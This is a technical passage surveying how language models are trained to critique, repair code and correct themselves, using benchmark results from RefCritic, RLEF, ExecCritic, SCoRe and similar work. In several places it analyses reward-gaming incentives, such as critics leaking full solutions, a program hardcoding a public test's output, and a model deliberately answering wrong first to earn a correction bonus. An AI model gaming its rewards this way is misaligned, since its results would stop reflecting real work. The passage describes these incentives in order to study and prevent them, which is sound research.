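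The average covers the sampled critiques of the same draft. The setting β (beta) limits how far the critic moves from its starting point. With β set to 0.5, the exponentials are exp(1.8) = 6.05 and exp(1) = 2.72, and their average is 4.38. The target ratio of new to old probability is therefore 1.38 for the comment about hours and 0.62 for the vague one. The loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the actual ratio and the target ratio.

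In the real experiment, critics wrote four critiques per draft on five kinds of task, including dialogue, summaries and maths. A model with 72 billion parameters judged each revision twice, swapping the order of draft and revision the second time. The table shows results for the critic based on Llama 3 8B, averaged over five generators. GPT-4 was the judge in this test, and utility is scored from 0 to 100.

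| Source of the critique | Utility | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, the generator revises its own draft | 72.6 | 54.4% | 22.9% |
| Llama 3 8B before training | 75.8 | 58.1% | 25.4% |
| The same, trained on which critiques a judge prefers | 72.9 | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| The same, trained on utility | 84.3 | 71.0% | 32.3% |
| Llama 3 70B, untrained | 82.2 | 76.1% | 36.9% |

The first row is a control in which the corrector retries without a critique. It already scores 72.6, so a high utility score does not by itself show that a critique helped. Relative to this control, the benefit of the 8B model's critiques on GSM8K rose from 3.7 points before training to 16.5 points afterwards. The correctors did not change, so this is clear evidence that they could act on better critiques.

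Training the critic on utility worked much better than training it on preferences between critiques. In a human evaluation on 200 drafts, people preferred the utility-trained critic's critiques by only 38% to 29.5%, but they preferred the resulting revisions by 47.5% to 27%. The preference-trained critic often wrote a more thorough analysis but gave vaguer suggestions for how to revise.

### Rewarding the verdict as well

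Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, started from a similar mismatch in maths. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 10,000 critiques from a stronger reasoning model. On AIME 2025 problems, its accuracy at judging whether solutions were right rose from 51.8% to 80.6%. But the generator's accuracy after revising its solutions was only 15.0% with the fine-tuned model's critiques, compared with 14.5% with critiques from the model before fine-tuning. Some critiques reached the right verdict through bad reasoning, and others located an error without offering a usable suggestion.

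Their reinforcement learning therefore uses two rewards:

reward = verdict score + λ × revision score

The verdict score is 1 if the critic correctly judges whether the draft is right and 0 otherwise. The revision score is the share of revisions that reach the right answer, and it counts only if the draft was wrong and the critic said so. λ is the weight on the revision score. In the grooming example, with λ = 1, the comment about hours would score 1 + 4/5 = 1.8 and the vague comment 1 + 1/5 = 1.2, provided both came with the verdict "wrong". A critic that approved the draft would score 0.

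Generating eight revisions for every critique is expensive, so Tang and colleagues trained for 600 steps with λ at 0 and then 300 steps with λ at 1. To find out what the revision score contributed, they also ran the second stage with λ still at 0. These are the generator's accuracies after one round of critique and revision:

| Training of the Qwen critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
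|---|---|---|---|
| No critic, first answers | 14.4% | 13.7% | 45.8% |
| Fine-tuning only | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Verdict reward in both stages | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Verdict reward, then both rewards | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

Most of the improvement came without the revision score, which added 1.3 to 2.1 points. For a critic based on a stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the full method raised AIME 2025 accuracy from 49.1% to 56.3%. But adding the revision score in the second stage didn't help on the other two sets, where accuracy went from 73.5% to 72.8% and from 80.4% to 80.3%.

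Rewarding the critic for accurate verdicts can help in two ways. First, the critic reasons before it gives a verdict, so better verdicts may come with better explanations. Second, the system revises only the solutions that the critic rejects, so a more accurate critic sends more wrong answers back to the generator and leaves more right answers alone. A run in which the generator received only the verdict, without the explanation, would separate these effects.

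### When the critic solves the problem

None of these rewards depends on how a critique improves the revision. If a critic wrote "Add c = b/60 and print c" about the grooming program, all five revisions would probably print 20, and the critique would have a utility of 1. A critic tuned to a fixed corrector may therefore learn to solve the problem and pass on the solution, especially if the corrector has trouble with hints.

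Several results fit this explanation. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the untrained 70B critic led to more correct maths answers than the trained 8B critic, although its overall utility was lower. A larger critic can solve more of the problems itself. People who compared critiques praised the trained critic's concrete suggestions and detailed revision steps, which may be good teaching or may give away most of the answer. Programs revised with Xie and colleagues' critic were less similar to their drafts than programs revised after self-criticism (0.31 versus 0.48 on average), which suggests that the critic often proposed a different solution.

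During reinforcement learning, the critiques from Tang and colleagues' Qwen critic grew from about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 3,500, which is long enough to work out the problem. The researchers had filtered the initial fine-tuning data to remove critiques that might leak solutions, but rewarding successful revisions during reinforcement learning would still favour leaks. A simple control would be to ask the trained critic to answer the problems directly. If it scored as high as the full system, the corrector would have contributed little.

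There is also some evidence against this explanation. GPT-4o solved 20.6% of the CodeContests problems in its first drafts, compared with 7.9% for the model from which the CTRL critic was trained. The critic still raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 23.0% after one revision and 25.5% after five, probably in part by finding errors in programs it could not have written itself. On LiveCodeBench, however, GPT-4o did better with its own critiques (34.8%) than with the trained critic's (33.4%).

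Yu and colleagues list the untrained corrector as a limitation and want to teach correctors to use critiques better. If Cupiał and colleagues are right that the student usually matters more than the teacher, there is more potential improvement in training the corrector than in training the critic.

### Training both at once

Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026), in *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, train the critic and the corrector together with a method called Bi-NAC. One model writes a draft, a critic comments on it, and the first model revises it. Both are rewarded only if the final answer is right. With φ (phi) for the critic's weights, θ (theta) for the corrector's and J for the expected share of right revisions, the aim is:

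choose φ to maximise J(φ, θ*(φ)), where θ*(φ) is the best corrector for that critic

The problem is "bilevel" because one optimisation is inside another: the critic should be judged by how well a corrector can do after adapting to it. Finding the best corrector for every possible critic would be far too expensive, so Singh and colleagues instead maximise

J(φ, θ) + λ × [J(φ, θ) − J(φ, θ*(φ))]

The part in square brackets is zero if the corrector has fully adapted to the critic and negative otherwise. Because the critic and the corrector have the same goal, the best solution to the bilevel problem is also the best solution to the simpler problem of maximising J(φ, θ) over both sets of weights. The extra term can help training reach a good solution, but it doesn't change which solution is best.

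The paper uses MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems, to compare training neither model, one or both, with Llama 3.2 1B in each role. It reports the final accuracy, the net gain from revision and the share of problems that revision fixed. The first-attempt and "broken" columns were calculated from these by subtraction. All figures are percentages of all problems.

| Trained | First attempt | After revision | Fixed | Broken |
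|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25.8 | 35.4 | 12.2 | 2.6 |
| Corrector, with a fixed generic message | 32.2 | 39.6 | 17.8 | 10.4 |
| Critic | 29.2 | 38.0 | 16.0 | 7.2 |
| Both, without the extra term | 32.2 | 41.8 | 19.2 | 9.6 |
| Both, with the extra term | 35.2 | 46.6 | 21.2 | 9.8 |

Training both models with the extra term gave the best final accuracy, 11.2 points above training neither. Most of that gain came from the model getting better at solving problems on the first attempt, where accuracy rose by 9.4 points. The net gain from revision grew by only 1.8 points, from 9.6 to 11.4. The trained pair fixed about a third of wrong drafts, twice the rate of the untrained pair, but it also made 28% of correct drafts wrong, compared with 10% for the untrained pair.

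The smaller differences in the table may also be unreliable. Training only the critic leaves the model that writes the drafts unchanged, so its first attempts should score the same as those of the untrained pair. They scored 3.4 points higher, probably by chance. The 4.8-point benefit of the extra term is not much larger.

A test with Qwen3 1.7B shows the effect of training on revision more clearly because the trained and untrained systems both started at 62.4% accuracy. One round of critique and revision raised accuracy to 70.2% with training and 65.6% without. After four rounds, accuracy was 70.8% with training and 63.3% without. Training improved revision in this test, but the comparison doesn't show whether the gain came from the critic or the corrector.

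Singh and colleagues also trained a single 1B model to draft, criticise and revise. It scored 46.8% on MATH-500 and 65.2% on a set of programming tasks, while the pair of 1B models scored 46.6% and 66.7%, so a separate critic was hardly necessary. The single model receives no outside critiques, so its improvement must come from better solving, better self-criticism or better use of its own critiques. Testing whether the corrector had learned to use critiques in general would require giving it critiques from a critic that took no part in its training.

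## How do code repair models learn from errors, tests and traces?

Compilers and test suites don't need to be trained, and they can give feedback on millions of drafts at little cost. Running the revised program shows whether the repair worked, so the same tool can supply both the feedback and the reward. Tests can miss faults, but they spare developers from having to pay people or rely on another model for feedback and rewards, as they must for essays or advice.

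Most early work on getting large language models to debug their own programs used prompting rather than training. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023) reports gains of up to 12% on tasks with unit tests, which are short checks of a program's behaviour, and 2–3% on database queries that had no tests. Smaller models were much worse at repairing their programs when prompted. StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters, repaired 4.4% of its wrong programs on MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks, while GPT-3.5 Turbo repaired 28.9%. In *LeDex*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) give this gap as a reason to train models to repair code.

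### One bug, three kinds of feedback

Suppose the program about Jennifer's dachshunds is missing the line that converts minutes to hours: `a = 20*2; b = a*30; answer = c`. A compiler would reject this program because `c` is undefined. If someone replaces `c` with `b`, the program compiles but prints the answer in minutes, 1200. The missing line can lead to three kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | What it contains | What it leaves open |
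|---|---|---|
| Compiler error | Line 3: `c` undeclared | What `c` was supposed to be |
| Failed test | Expected 20, got 1200 | Which line is at fault |
| Trace | `a = 40`, `b = 1200`, `answer = 1200` | Which of these values is wrong |

The compiler error gives a location, but it concerns only the language's rules, so the hasty repair removes the message and keeps the bug. The failed test shows that the result is 60 times too large, which is a strong hint here, but a wrong number could come from any part of a long program. The trace, which records the variables after each line, shows that the number never changes after the second line. The model still has to use the problem statement to work out that Jennifer wants the answer in hours.

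### Repair pairs from compiler errors

*Graph-based, Self-Supervised Program Repair from Diagnostic Feedback* (Yasunaga and Liang, 2020) introduces DrRepair, a model that reads a broken program and the compiler's first error message, picks a line to change and rewrites it. The mistake is often on a different line from the one in the message. In one of the paper's examples, the compiler rejects line 9, which gets the size of `a`, but the mistake is on line 5, which declares `a` as a single character instead of a string. DrRepair therefore links each name in the message to every place where it occurs in the program.

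Yasunaga and Liang made training pairs by damaging working programs. A script deleted, inserted or replaced punctuation, types, names and keywords, imitating errors common among students, professionals and code-writing models. They kept the versions that failed to compile, together with the compiler's messages, and used the original programs as targets. They made 1.5 million extra pairs this way from about 310,000 programs on a competition website.

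They tested DrRepair on 6,971 C programs that students had written and that did not compile, with up to five repairs for each.

| Version | Artificial errors repaired | Students' programs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Without compiler messages | 70.8% | 34.0% |
| With compiler messages | 70.9% | 62.5% |
| With links between names as well | 74.8% | 66.4% |
| With the 1.5 million extra pairs as well | 80.2% | 68.2% |

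Compiler messages made almost no difference to repair on artificial errors, apparently because the model had learned to recognise and undo the script's damage. On real errors, they improved repair by 28.5 points, a gain that testing only on artificial errors would have missed. This is good evidence that a model can learn to use feedback, since the versions with and without messages trained on the same damaged programs and had the same number of attempts. Some of the gain may come just from the line number in the message.

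The following year, Yasunaga and Liang (2021), in *Break-It-Fix-It*, tackled the difference between artificial and real errors. People forget a closing parenthesis far more often when one pair sits inside another, for example, but random damage removes parentheses anywhere. Their method trains two models, a fixer and a breaker:

1. The fixer, which starts out trained on random damage, tries to repair real broken code. The algorithm keeps the repairs that a parser accepts. (A parser checks whether code follows the grammar of the language.)
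2. The breaker trains on the same pairs in reverse, so it learns to turn good code into code with realistic errors.
3. The breaker damages more good code, and the algorithm keeps the results that the parser rejects.
4. The fixer trains on the pairs from steps 1 and 3, and the cycle repeats.

On 15,000 broken Python snippets from GitHub, two rounds raised the fixer's accuracy from 62.0% to 90.5%. Extra training on random damage alone raised it only to about 63%. The breaker was most useful when real errors were scarce. With 2,300 real broken snippets instead of 23,000, the fixer reached 86.7% with the breaker and 78.5% without it. When the method started from DrRepair, accuracy on a held-out part of the students' programs rose from 66.1% to 71.7%, again with up to five repairs.

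In the Python experiment, the fixer saw only the broken code, and the parser only checked whether code was valid. The 28.5-point gain therefore came from better training pairs, not from reading feedback. Both projects counted a repair as successful if the code compiled or parsed, and the Python experiment also required the fixer to change fewer than five tokens. By these standards, replacing `c` with `b` in the grooming program would count as a successful repair.

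### Training on traces and explanations

To repair a program that runs but gives the wrong result, a model has to work out what the program does. In *NExT*, Ni, Allamanis and colleagues (2024) gave a model the program's execution trace as comments in the code. In one example, a function should sort numbers into an odd list and an even list. The comments record that `n` becomes 1 in step 3 and that `even_list` becomes `[1]` in step 4, which suggests that the error is in the condition between these two lines. To save space, the comments list only the variables that changed and skip the middle of long loops.

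The training data came from 10,047 wrong programs that language models had written for MBPP. For each program, PaLM 2-L, a Google model from 2023, read the task, the code, the tests and the trace, then wrote 32 explanations, each with a repair. Ni and colleagues kept the explanations whose repairs passed all the tests and fine-tuned the model on them. They ran ten rounds of this, using only tasks that the model had originally solved in at most 10% of attempts.

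These are the shares of 1,468 other faulty programs that the model repaired in a single attempt:

| Training | With trace | Without trace |
|---|---|---|
| None, prompted with examples | 23.2% | 19.0% |
| With traces | 49.3% | 40.8% |
| Without traces | not tested | 44.1% |

Training with traces raised accuracy by 21.8 points even when the model was tested without them, so most of the improvement was in general repair ability. The benefit of having a trace at test time also grew, from 4.2 points before training to 8.5 after. This growth is probably an overestimate, because a model that always had traces in training may do badly without them. Compared with a model trained without traces, the benefit is 5.2 points, only slightly more than the 4.2 before training.

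LeDex used a similar filter but got its explanations from a stronger model. Jiang and colleagues had StarCoder and CodeLlama write 20 programs for each of about 12,000 problems and collected the roughly 41,000 that failed a test. GPT-3.5 Turbo received each failed program with the error message or failed test, explained the fault and wrote a repair. About a third of the repairs (13,735) passed all the tests and became training data, along with their explanations. The filter does not check the explanations, so a wrong one would stay in the data if its repair passed the tests.

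After fine-tuning, reinforcement learning used separate scores for the explanation and the repair in each answer, because a good explanation can precede a bad repair. The repair score combined the share of tests passed with similarity to known correct repairs. The explanation score measured similarity to explanations that had led to correct repairs.

The table gives results for CodeLlama 13B on HumanEval, another set of short Python tasks. The model tried once to repair each wrong program and left the correct ones unchanged, so the fix rate can be calculated from the other two columns.

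| Version | First attempt | After one repair | Fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.1% | 45.8% | 14% |
| After fine-tuning | 41.7% | 58.4% | 29% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45.5% | 61.7% | 30% |

Fine-tuning doubled the fix rate. Reinforcement learning then raised the final score by 3.3 points, but almost all of this came from better first attempts. These figures don't show how much the error messages helped beyond the benefit of having a second attempt.

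Models repaired code about equally well whether or not they first explained the fault. In LeDex, the trained models' HumanEval scores with and without an explanation were within 1.5 points of each other. Ni and colleagues found that a model trained to repair without explaining had comparable accuracy on a single attempt, although explanations led to more varied repairs over many attempts. The explanations may be more useful to other models. Smaller models repaired 28.8% of the programs when given explanations from the trained PaLM 2-L, compared with 22.5% when given explanations from the untrained version.

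### Reinforcement learning over several attempts

Both of these methods train a model to repair a given program once. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trains a single model to write a program, read the test results and try again, up to three times. The model is shown the results of public tests, and a separate set of private tests helps decide the reward. If the same tests were used for both, the model could copy the expected outputs from the feedback into its next program.

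Each response earns a score r, less the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. The score depends on the outcome:

- +1 at the end of the episode, if the final program passes all public and private tests
- −1 at the end, if it fails any of them
- −0.2 for any response without valid code
- 0 otherwise

Suppose the model has to write a function that takes the minutes per dog, the number of dogs and the number of days, and returns the hours spent on grooming. The public test uses 20 minutes, 2 dogs and 30 days, with an expected output of 20. A private test uses 15 minutes, 3 dogs and 10 days, with an expected output of 7.5.

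In the first turn, the model multiplies the three inputs. The public test fails with "expected 20, got 1200", and r is 0. In the second turn, the model adds a division by 60. The public test passes, which ends the episode, and the private test passes too, so r is +1. If the model had instead written a function that always returns 20, the public test would still have passed, but the private test would have failed and r would have been −1.

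Training adjusts the probability of each response according to its advantage, which is the sum of rewards from that turn to the end, minus a second model's prediction of that sum. Suppose the prediction was −0.4 at the start and 0.2 after the failed test. Ignoring the drift penalty, the advantages are 1 − (−0.4) = 1.4 for the first response and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the second. Both are positive, so training makes both responses more likely, including the wrong draft. A model that got the function right immediately would also earn +1, so this scheme gives no extra reward for succeeding early.

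Gehring and colleagues trained two sizes of Llama 3.1 on CodeContests, a set of competition problems that Xie and colleagues later used for their critic. As a control, the same models made three independent attempts without feedback. The table shows the share of the 165 test problems that each system solved when submitting one program from at most three attempts.

| Model | Independent attempts | Attempts with feedback | Benefit of feedback |
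|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 11.8% | 10.5% | −1.3 |
| 8B, after training | 9.7% | 16.0% | +6.3 |
| 70B, before training | 26.2% | 27.4% | +1.2 |
| 70B, after training | 30.3% | 40.1% | +9.8 |

Before training, the two models did about as well with independent attempts as they did with test results. After training, both did clearly better with test results. The smaller model got worse at independent attempts, so all of its improvement came from the later turns. The larger model gained 4.1 points on independent attempts and 12.7 points with feedback.

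Some of the 70B model's improvement didn't require practice with feedback. After Gehring and colleagues trained it to solve problems in a single turn, its gain from feedback rose from 1.6 points to 5.6, though the baselines in these runs differed slightly. Fine-tuning on the 70B model's successful dialogues did not improve test-set results for either the 8B or the 70B model. When a separate model repaired programs written by an 8B model trained for single turns, accuracy reached 12.6%, compared with 16.0% for one model that learned both to write programs and to repair them.

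Gehring and colleagues tested whether trained models use the content of test results or just try something different after a failed draft. They replaced the real results with those from a faulty program for an unrelated problem. The models then repaired far fewer errors, and the loss in accuracy grew with the number of turns. But the chance that at least one of ten final programs was right fell only slightly. So the models use the content of the results to choose a repair, and when the content is useless they fall back on trying a variety of programs. Untrained models often returned the same program, so learning to vary their programs was an improvement in itself.

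Small models with little training may not learn to use the content of errors. In *Form, Not Content?* (July 2026), İşcan fine-tuned small add-on modules for code models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, using 1,964 examples that each contained a task, a failed program and its error. İşcan also trained a placebo module on the same errors, shuffled so that each was paired with the wrong task. On 40 hard tasks with four attempts each, the module trained on correctly paired errors solved 8, the placebo solved 10, and the model without a module solved 8. With so few tasks, the experiment could have detected only a large effect. İşcan also scored the programs only on public tests.

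### How much credit does a wrong draft deserve?

In RLEF, a wrong draft shares the reward for a later success. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega et al., 2025) instead avoids the question of how to credit wrong drafts by assuming "one-step recoverability", which means that a model can replace any wrong program with a right one in the next turn. A program's correctness depends only on the program and the problem, so an early mistake can't prevent a later attempt from being right.

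The μCode method lets the model make several attempts at each problem and trains a second model, the verifier, to predict which programs are correct. For each problem, the program the verifier scores highest becomes the training target for every turn, regardless of the earlier drafts and test results. The model then learns these targets through ordinary fine-tuning.

With up to three turns, the results were mixed. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 58.9% to 62.3% on MBPP but fell from 60.4% to 57.9% on HumanEval. A 1B model fell from 38.9% to 37.9% on MBPP but improved from 29.3% to 35.4% on HumanEval. When the 1B model wrote five programs per turn and the verifier picked one, μCode reached 50.7% on MBPP and 41.7% on HumanEval, compared with 48.5% and 34.3% for the original model with its own verifier.

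The assumption is reasonable for short exercises, but it weakens the model's incentive to use feedback. If one draft of the grooming program never converts minutes and another uses the wrong number of days, both get the same target, perhaps the solution that counts three groomings per hour. Test results can still help the model predict the target, but training doesn't reward it for repairing the fault in that particular draft. The assumption also fails when feedback adds information to the problem, such as the existence of a third dog.

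*MURPHY* (2025) instead gives a wrong draft credit for what follows from it. The model writes several programs for a problem, and each failed one goes back to it with the test results for several revisions. This produces a tree of attempts. The algorithm scores each program by the share of tests it passes, then passes the scores back up the tree under one of two rules:

- Max rule: a draft's score becomes the best score among itself and its revisions.
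- Mean rule: a draft's score becomes (own score + γ × average score of its revisions) / 2, where γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later success.

Suppose draft A never converts minutes to hours and passes no tests. One of its four revisions passes them all, and the other three pass none. Draft B rounds to whole hours and passes half the tests, as do all four of its revisions. With γ at 0.9, the scores are:

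| Draft | Own score | Max rule | Mean rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.48 |

Training makes drafts with above-average scores more likely, so the max rule favours A and the mean rule favours B. The rationale for the max rule is that a wrong program can be valuable if its failure reveals what to change. But the max rule also rewards luck. If every revision had a 25% chance of being right regardless of the draft, at least one of four would succeed 68% of the time, and the draft would get full credit. The algorithm would have to compare the draft's revisions with fresh attempts to measure whether the draft had helped.

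The main experiments on HumanEval and MBPP used the max rule. On those two benchmarks and LiveCodeBench, with models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, the method was up to 6 points more accurate than earlier multi-turn methods. For Qwen3 4B on LiveCodeBench, the gains after five attempts were 4.4 points on medium problems and 4.2 on hard ones. These gains are in final accuracy, so they include any improvement in the first attempt. *TGPR* (2025), which uses a tree search to find useful training attempts, reports a gain of up to 4.2 points on MBPP over standard reinforcement learning.

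### When a model has to write the tests

Unlike competition problems, bug reports from users usually don't come with tests. A model that repairs a large codebase may write its own test, but if it has misunderstood the report, the patch and the test can share the same mistake. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, September 2026) therefore gives the two jobs to separate agents. The test agent reads the bug report and writes a test without seeing any patch. A control program checks that the test fails on the original code and then freezes the test. The repair agent writes a patch, receives the test result and can revise the patch up to five times, but it can't change the test.

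In one example, the web framework Django should raise an error if a certain input has the wrong type. The first patch checked the type only if the input was not empty, so an empty list raised no error. The test failed as a result, and the repair agent corrected the condition.

The test agent and the repair agent both started as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The test agent was first trained on 5,000 examples from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it then earned a reward only if its test failed on the original code and passed on the reference repair. The reward was larger if the test also distinguished other correct patches from incorrect ones. The share of its tests that failed on the original code and passed on the reference repair rose from 22.2% to 62.2%. The repair agent was trained using results from reliable official tests. It earned 1.5 if its first patch passed all of them and 1.0 if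 a revised patch did.

The evaluation used SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The table gives the share solved.

| Source of the frozen test | Untrained repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| None, first patch only | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained Qwen | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Qwen | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Official tests | 69.4% | 77.6% |

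Training both agents raised the result from 61.2% to 72.6%. Better first patches accounted for 7.1 points of the gain and revision for 4.3. The trained repair agent gained only slightly more from good tests than the untrained one. With official tests, for example, it gained 9.3 points instead of 8.2. Tao and colleagues also note that revision takes extra computation, so comparing it with a single first patch does not properly control for the benefit of simply trying again.

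Another comparison better isolates the effect of practice with feedback. Tao and colleagues trained another repair agent in the standard way, without test-guided revision. It solved 68.7% of problems with its first patch and 70.3% after revising with the trained agent's tests, a gain of 1.6 points. The agent that had practised with feedback went from 68.3% to 72.6%, a gain of 4.3 points. Since the two agents started almost level, practice seems to explain the difference in gains, which amounts to about 13 problems.

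Bad tests hurt the trained repair agent almost as much as the untrained one (3.7 points, compared with 3.9). The agent is allowed to submit a patch that fails the test if it judges the test to be wrong, but training gave little incentive for this, because the test was always sound and a patch that failed it received a reward of only 0.1.

### From error messages to a reviewer's remarks

RLEF and DrRepair show that training can make a model use external feedback, and their controls are better than those in most work on written critiques. However, their feedback is unusually easy to trust. If a compiler reports that `c` is undeclared, then `c` is undeclared, whereas a reviewer may misread the code, object to something harmless or have different taste. A model that has received only sound feedback gets no practice in judging whether feedback is sound, which may be why ExecCritic's repair agent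 followed bad tests even after training.

Error messages also come in a limited number of forms. The script that damaged programs for DrRepair produced 156 types of compiler error, whereas reviewers can phrase a single objection in many ways. Gehring and colleagues tested their models on two benchmarks with slightly different feedback formats. For the 8B model, the benefit of feedback grew by 3.4 points on HumanEval+ and 3.9 on MBPP+. For the 70B model, it stayed at 1.8 points on HumanEval+ and grew by only 1.3 on MBPP+. The skill therefore transfers to some extent between formats, but two layouts of test results are much more alike than test results and ordinary language.

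A written comment is in one respect easier to use than test output, because it often states the repair. "Divide the total by 60" requires less thought than "expected 20, got 1200". Yasunaga and Liang suggested in 2020 that their approach could also teach a model to edit essays according to written feedback. Designing the reward would be harder. Suppose a reviewer of the finished grooming program asks for `b` to be renamed `total_minutes`. The program passes every test with either name, so a model rewarded only for passing tests would get the same reward if it ignored the request.

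## Can reinforcement learning teach a model to correct itself?

In self-correction, a model has to find its mistakes without outside help, such as the error messages available to a code repair model. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues trained models to do this with a method called SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning). The model answers a problem, receives a fixed request to correct any errors, and answers again. A program checks both answers during training, but nothing checks them at test time, so the model has to judge for itself whether to change anything.

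Before arriving at SCoRe, the researchers tried supervised fine-tuning and ordinary reinforcement learning. Both mostly taught the model to leave its answer alone.

### Why imitating corrections failed

Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer and revise many competition maths problems. They built one training set from the revisions that turned a wrong answer into a right one. They built another by pairing wrong answers with right answers to the same problem, much as Welleck and colleagues had done, but they trained a single model to both answer and revise. They also made a larger version of each set by adding pairs in which both answers were right, to teach the model not to make right answers wrong. The table shows accuracy on 500 test problems.

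| Training examples | First answer | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| The same, plus right answers kept right | 53.6% | 54.0% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% |
| The same, plus right answers kept right | 55.0% | 55.0% |

Training on successful corrections alone made the drop in accuracy from first to second answer slightly larger. Every draft in that set was wrong, so the model had no examples of when to leave an answer alone. The paired set produced a gain of 1.8 points, or nine problems, mainly because the model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. After training on the larger paired set, revision changed no answers from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

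One cause is that the stored drafts go out of date, because training changes the model and therefore its mistakes.

The other cause is the copying that Wang and colleagues saw in their edit model. Before fine-tuning, Gemini sometimes rewrote large parts of its answer, while the fine-tuned versions often changed nothing. Fresh drafts would remove the first cause, but Kumar and colleagues found that they do not stop the copying.

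### Why ordinary reinforcement learning collapsed

Kumar and colleagues next tried reinforcement learning on newly generated drafts. They rewarded the model only for a correct second answer, expecting second answers to improve more than first answers. Instead, both improved by about the same amount, and the model soon learned to give the same answer twice in most cases.

Rewarding only the second answer doesn't distinguish correcting a mistake from being right both times. On the grooming problem, a model earns 1 whether it answers 1200 and then 20, or 20 both times. Rewarding both answers makes matters worse, because answering 20 twice then earns 2 and correcting the mistake earns only 1.

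A model can learn to answer the training problems correctly on the first attempt, without ever needing to revise its answers. When it later gets a new problem wrong, it has had no practice in finding the mistake. Large models have more than enough capacity to learn this way, and the reward does not discourage it.

### SCoRe's two stages

The first stage of SCoRe rewards only the second answer and strongly penalises the model if its first answers drift from the original model's. For maths, this penalty has ten times the weight of the usual drift penalty. The model can't get more reward by improving its first answers, so it has to learn to change them in its second attempt.

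The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the first and second answers, 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and α (alpha) is 10. Leaving aside the drift penalties, the four possible outcomes earn these rewards:

| First answer → second answer | r₁ | r₂ | Bonus | Reward for second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
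| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong → right | 0 | 1 | +10 | 11 |
| Right → wrong | 1 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Right → right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Correcting an answer now earns far more than repeating a right one, and spoiling a right answer is very costly.

Over both answers, a correction earns a total reward of 11, while a right answer given twice earns only 2, so the model could increase its total reward by giving a wrong answer first and then correcting it. SCoRe avoids this by crediting each answer only with its own reward. The first answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, regardless of the second answer.

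Kumar and colleagues also tried passing 80% of the second answer's reward back to the first, with α set to 1, but the model went back to leaving its answers unchanged. This is probably because the first answer gets more reward when it is right and repeated (1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8) than when it is wrong and later corrected (0.8 × 2 = 1.6). With α at 10, the second figure would be 8.8, and the model would get more reward by deliberately answering wrong first. The size of the bonus and the share of reward passed back therefore have to be chosen together.

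### What SCoRe gained

These are the results on the same 500 maths problems, including versions with part of the method removed:

| Version | First answer | After revision | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on single answers | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| SCoRe without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
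| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| Imitation of successful corrections in the second stage | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |

The 15.6-point improvement in self-correction reported in the abstract is the difference between the original model's loss of 11.2 points from revising and SCoRe's gain of 4.4. Most of it comes from revision no longer lowering accuracy. The original model's first answers, which a sensible user would have kept, were 52.6% accurate. SCoRe's final accuracy is 11.8 points higher, with 7.4 from better first answers and 4.4 from revision. Training on single answers reached 61.8% without any revision, which is 2.6 points, or 13 problems, below SCoRe's second answers. The first stage and the bonus each seem to help, but removing them reduced the number of problems solved by only 15 and 9 respectively.

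The corrections can be quite specific. One problem asks for the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. The model correctly reduced the product to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 but then gave the remainder of 192 as 1. In its second answer, it replaced the 8 with its remainder, 1, before multiplying. This gave 24, which is much easier to divide by 7, and the model got the right remainder of 3. Kumar and colleagues noticed that the model often wrote out more steps in its second answer, especially in calculations.

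Training covered only two answers per problem. When the researchers asked for up to ten, accuracy rose slightly after the second and then levelled off.

### Repairing someone else's program is easier

For programming, Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP and tested it on HumanEval, where it revised its own programs. They also gave it faulty MBPP programs written by PaLM 2, another Google model.

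| Training | HumanEval, first answer | HumanEval, after revision | PaLM 2's programs repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 56.7% | 47.3% |
| Wrong programs paired with right ones | 56.1% | 54.3% | 59.8% |
| SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 60.6% |

Simple training on pairs did almost as well as SCoRe at revising PaLM 2's programs. But when the models revised their own programs, the pair-trained model lost 1.8 points, while the untrained model gained 3.0 and SCoRe gained 12.2. On its first attempt, SCoRe solved only two fewer of the 164 problems than the untrained model, so there is little sign that it learned to give wrong first answers in order to correct them.

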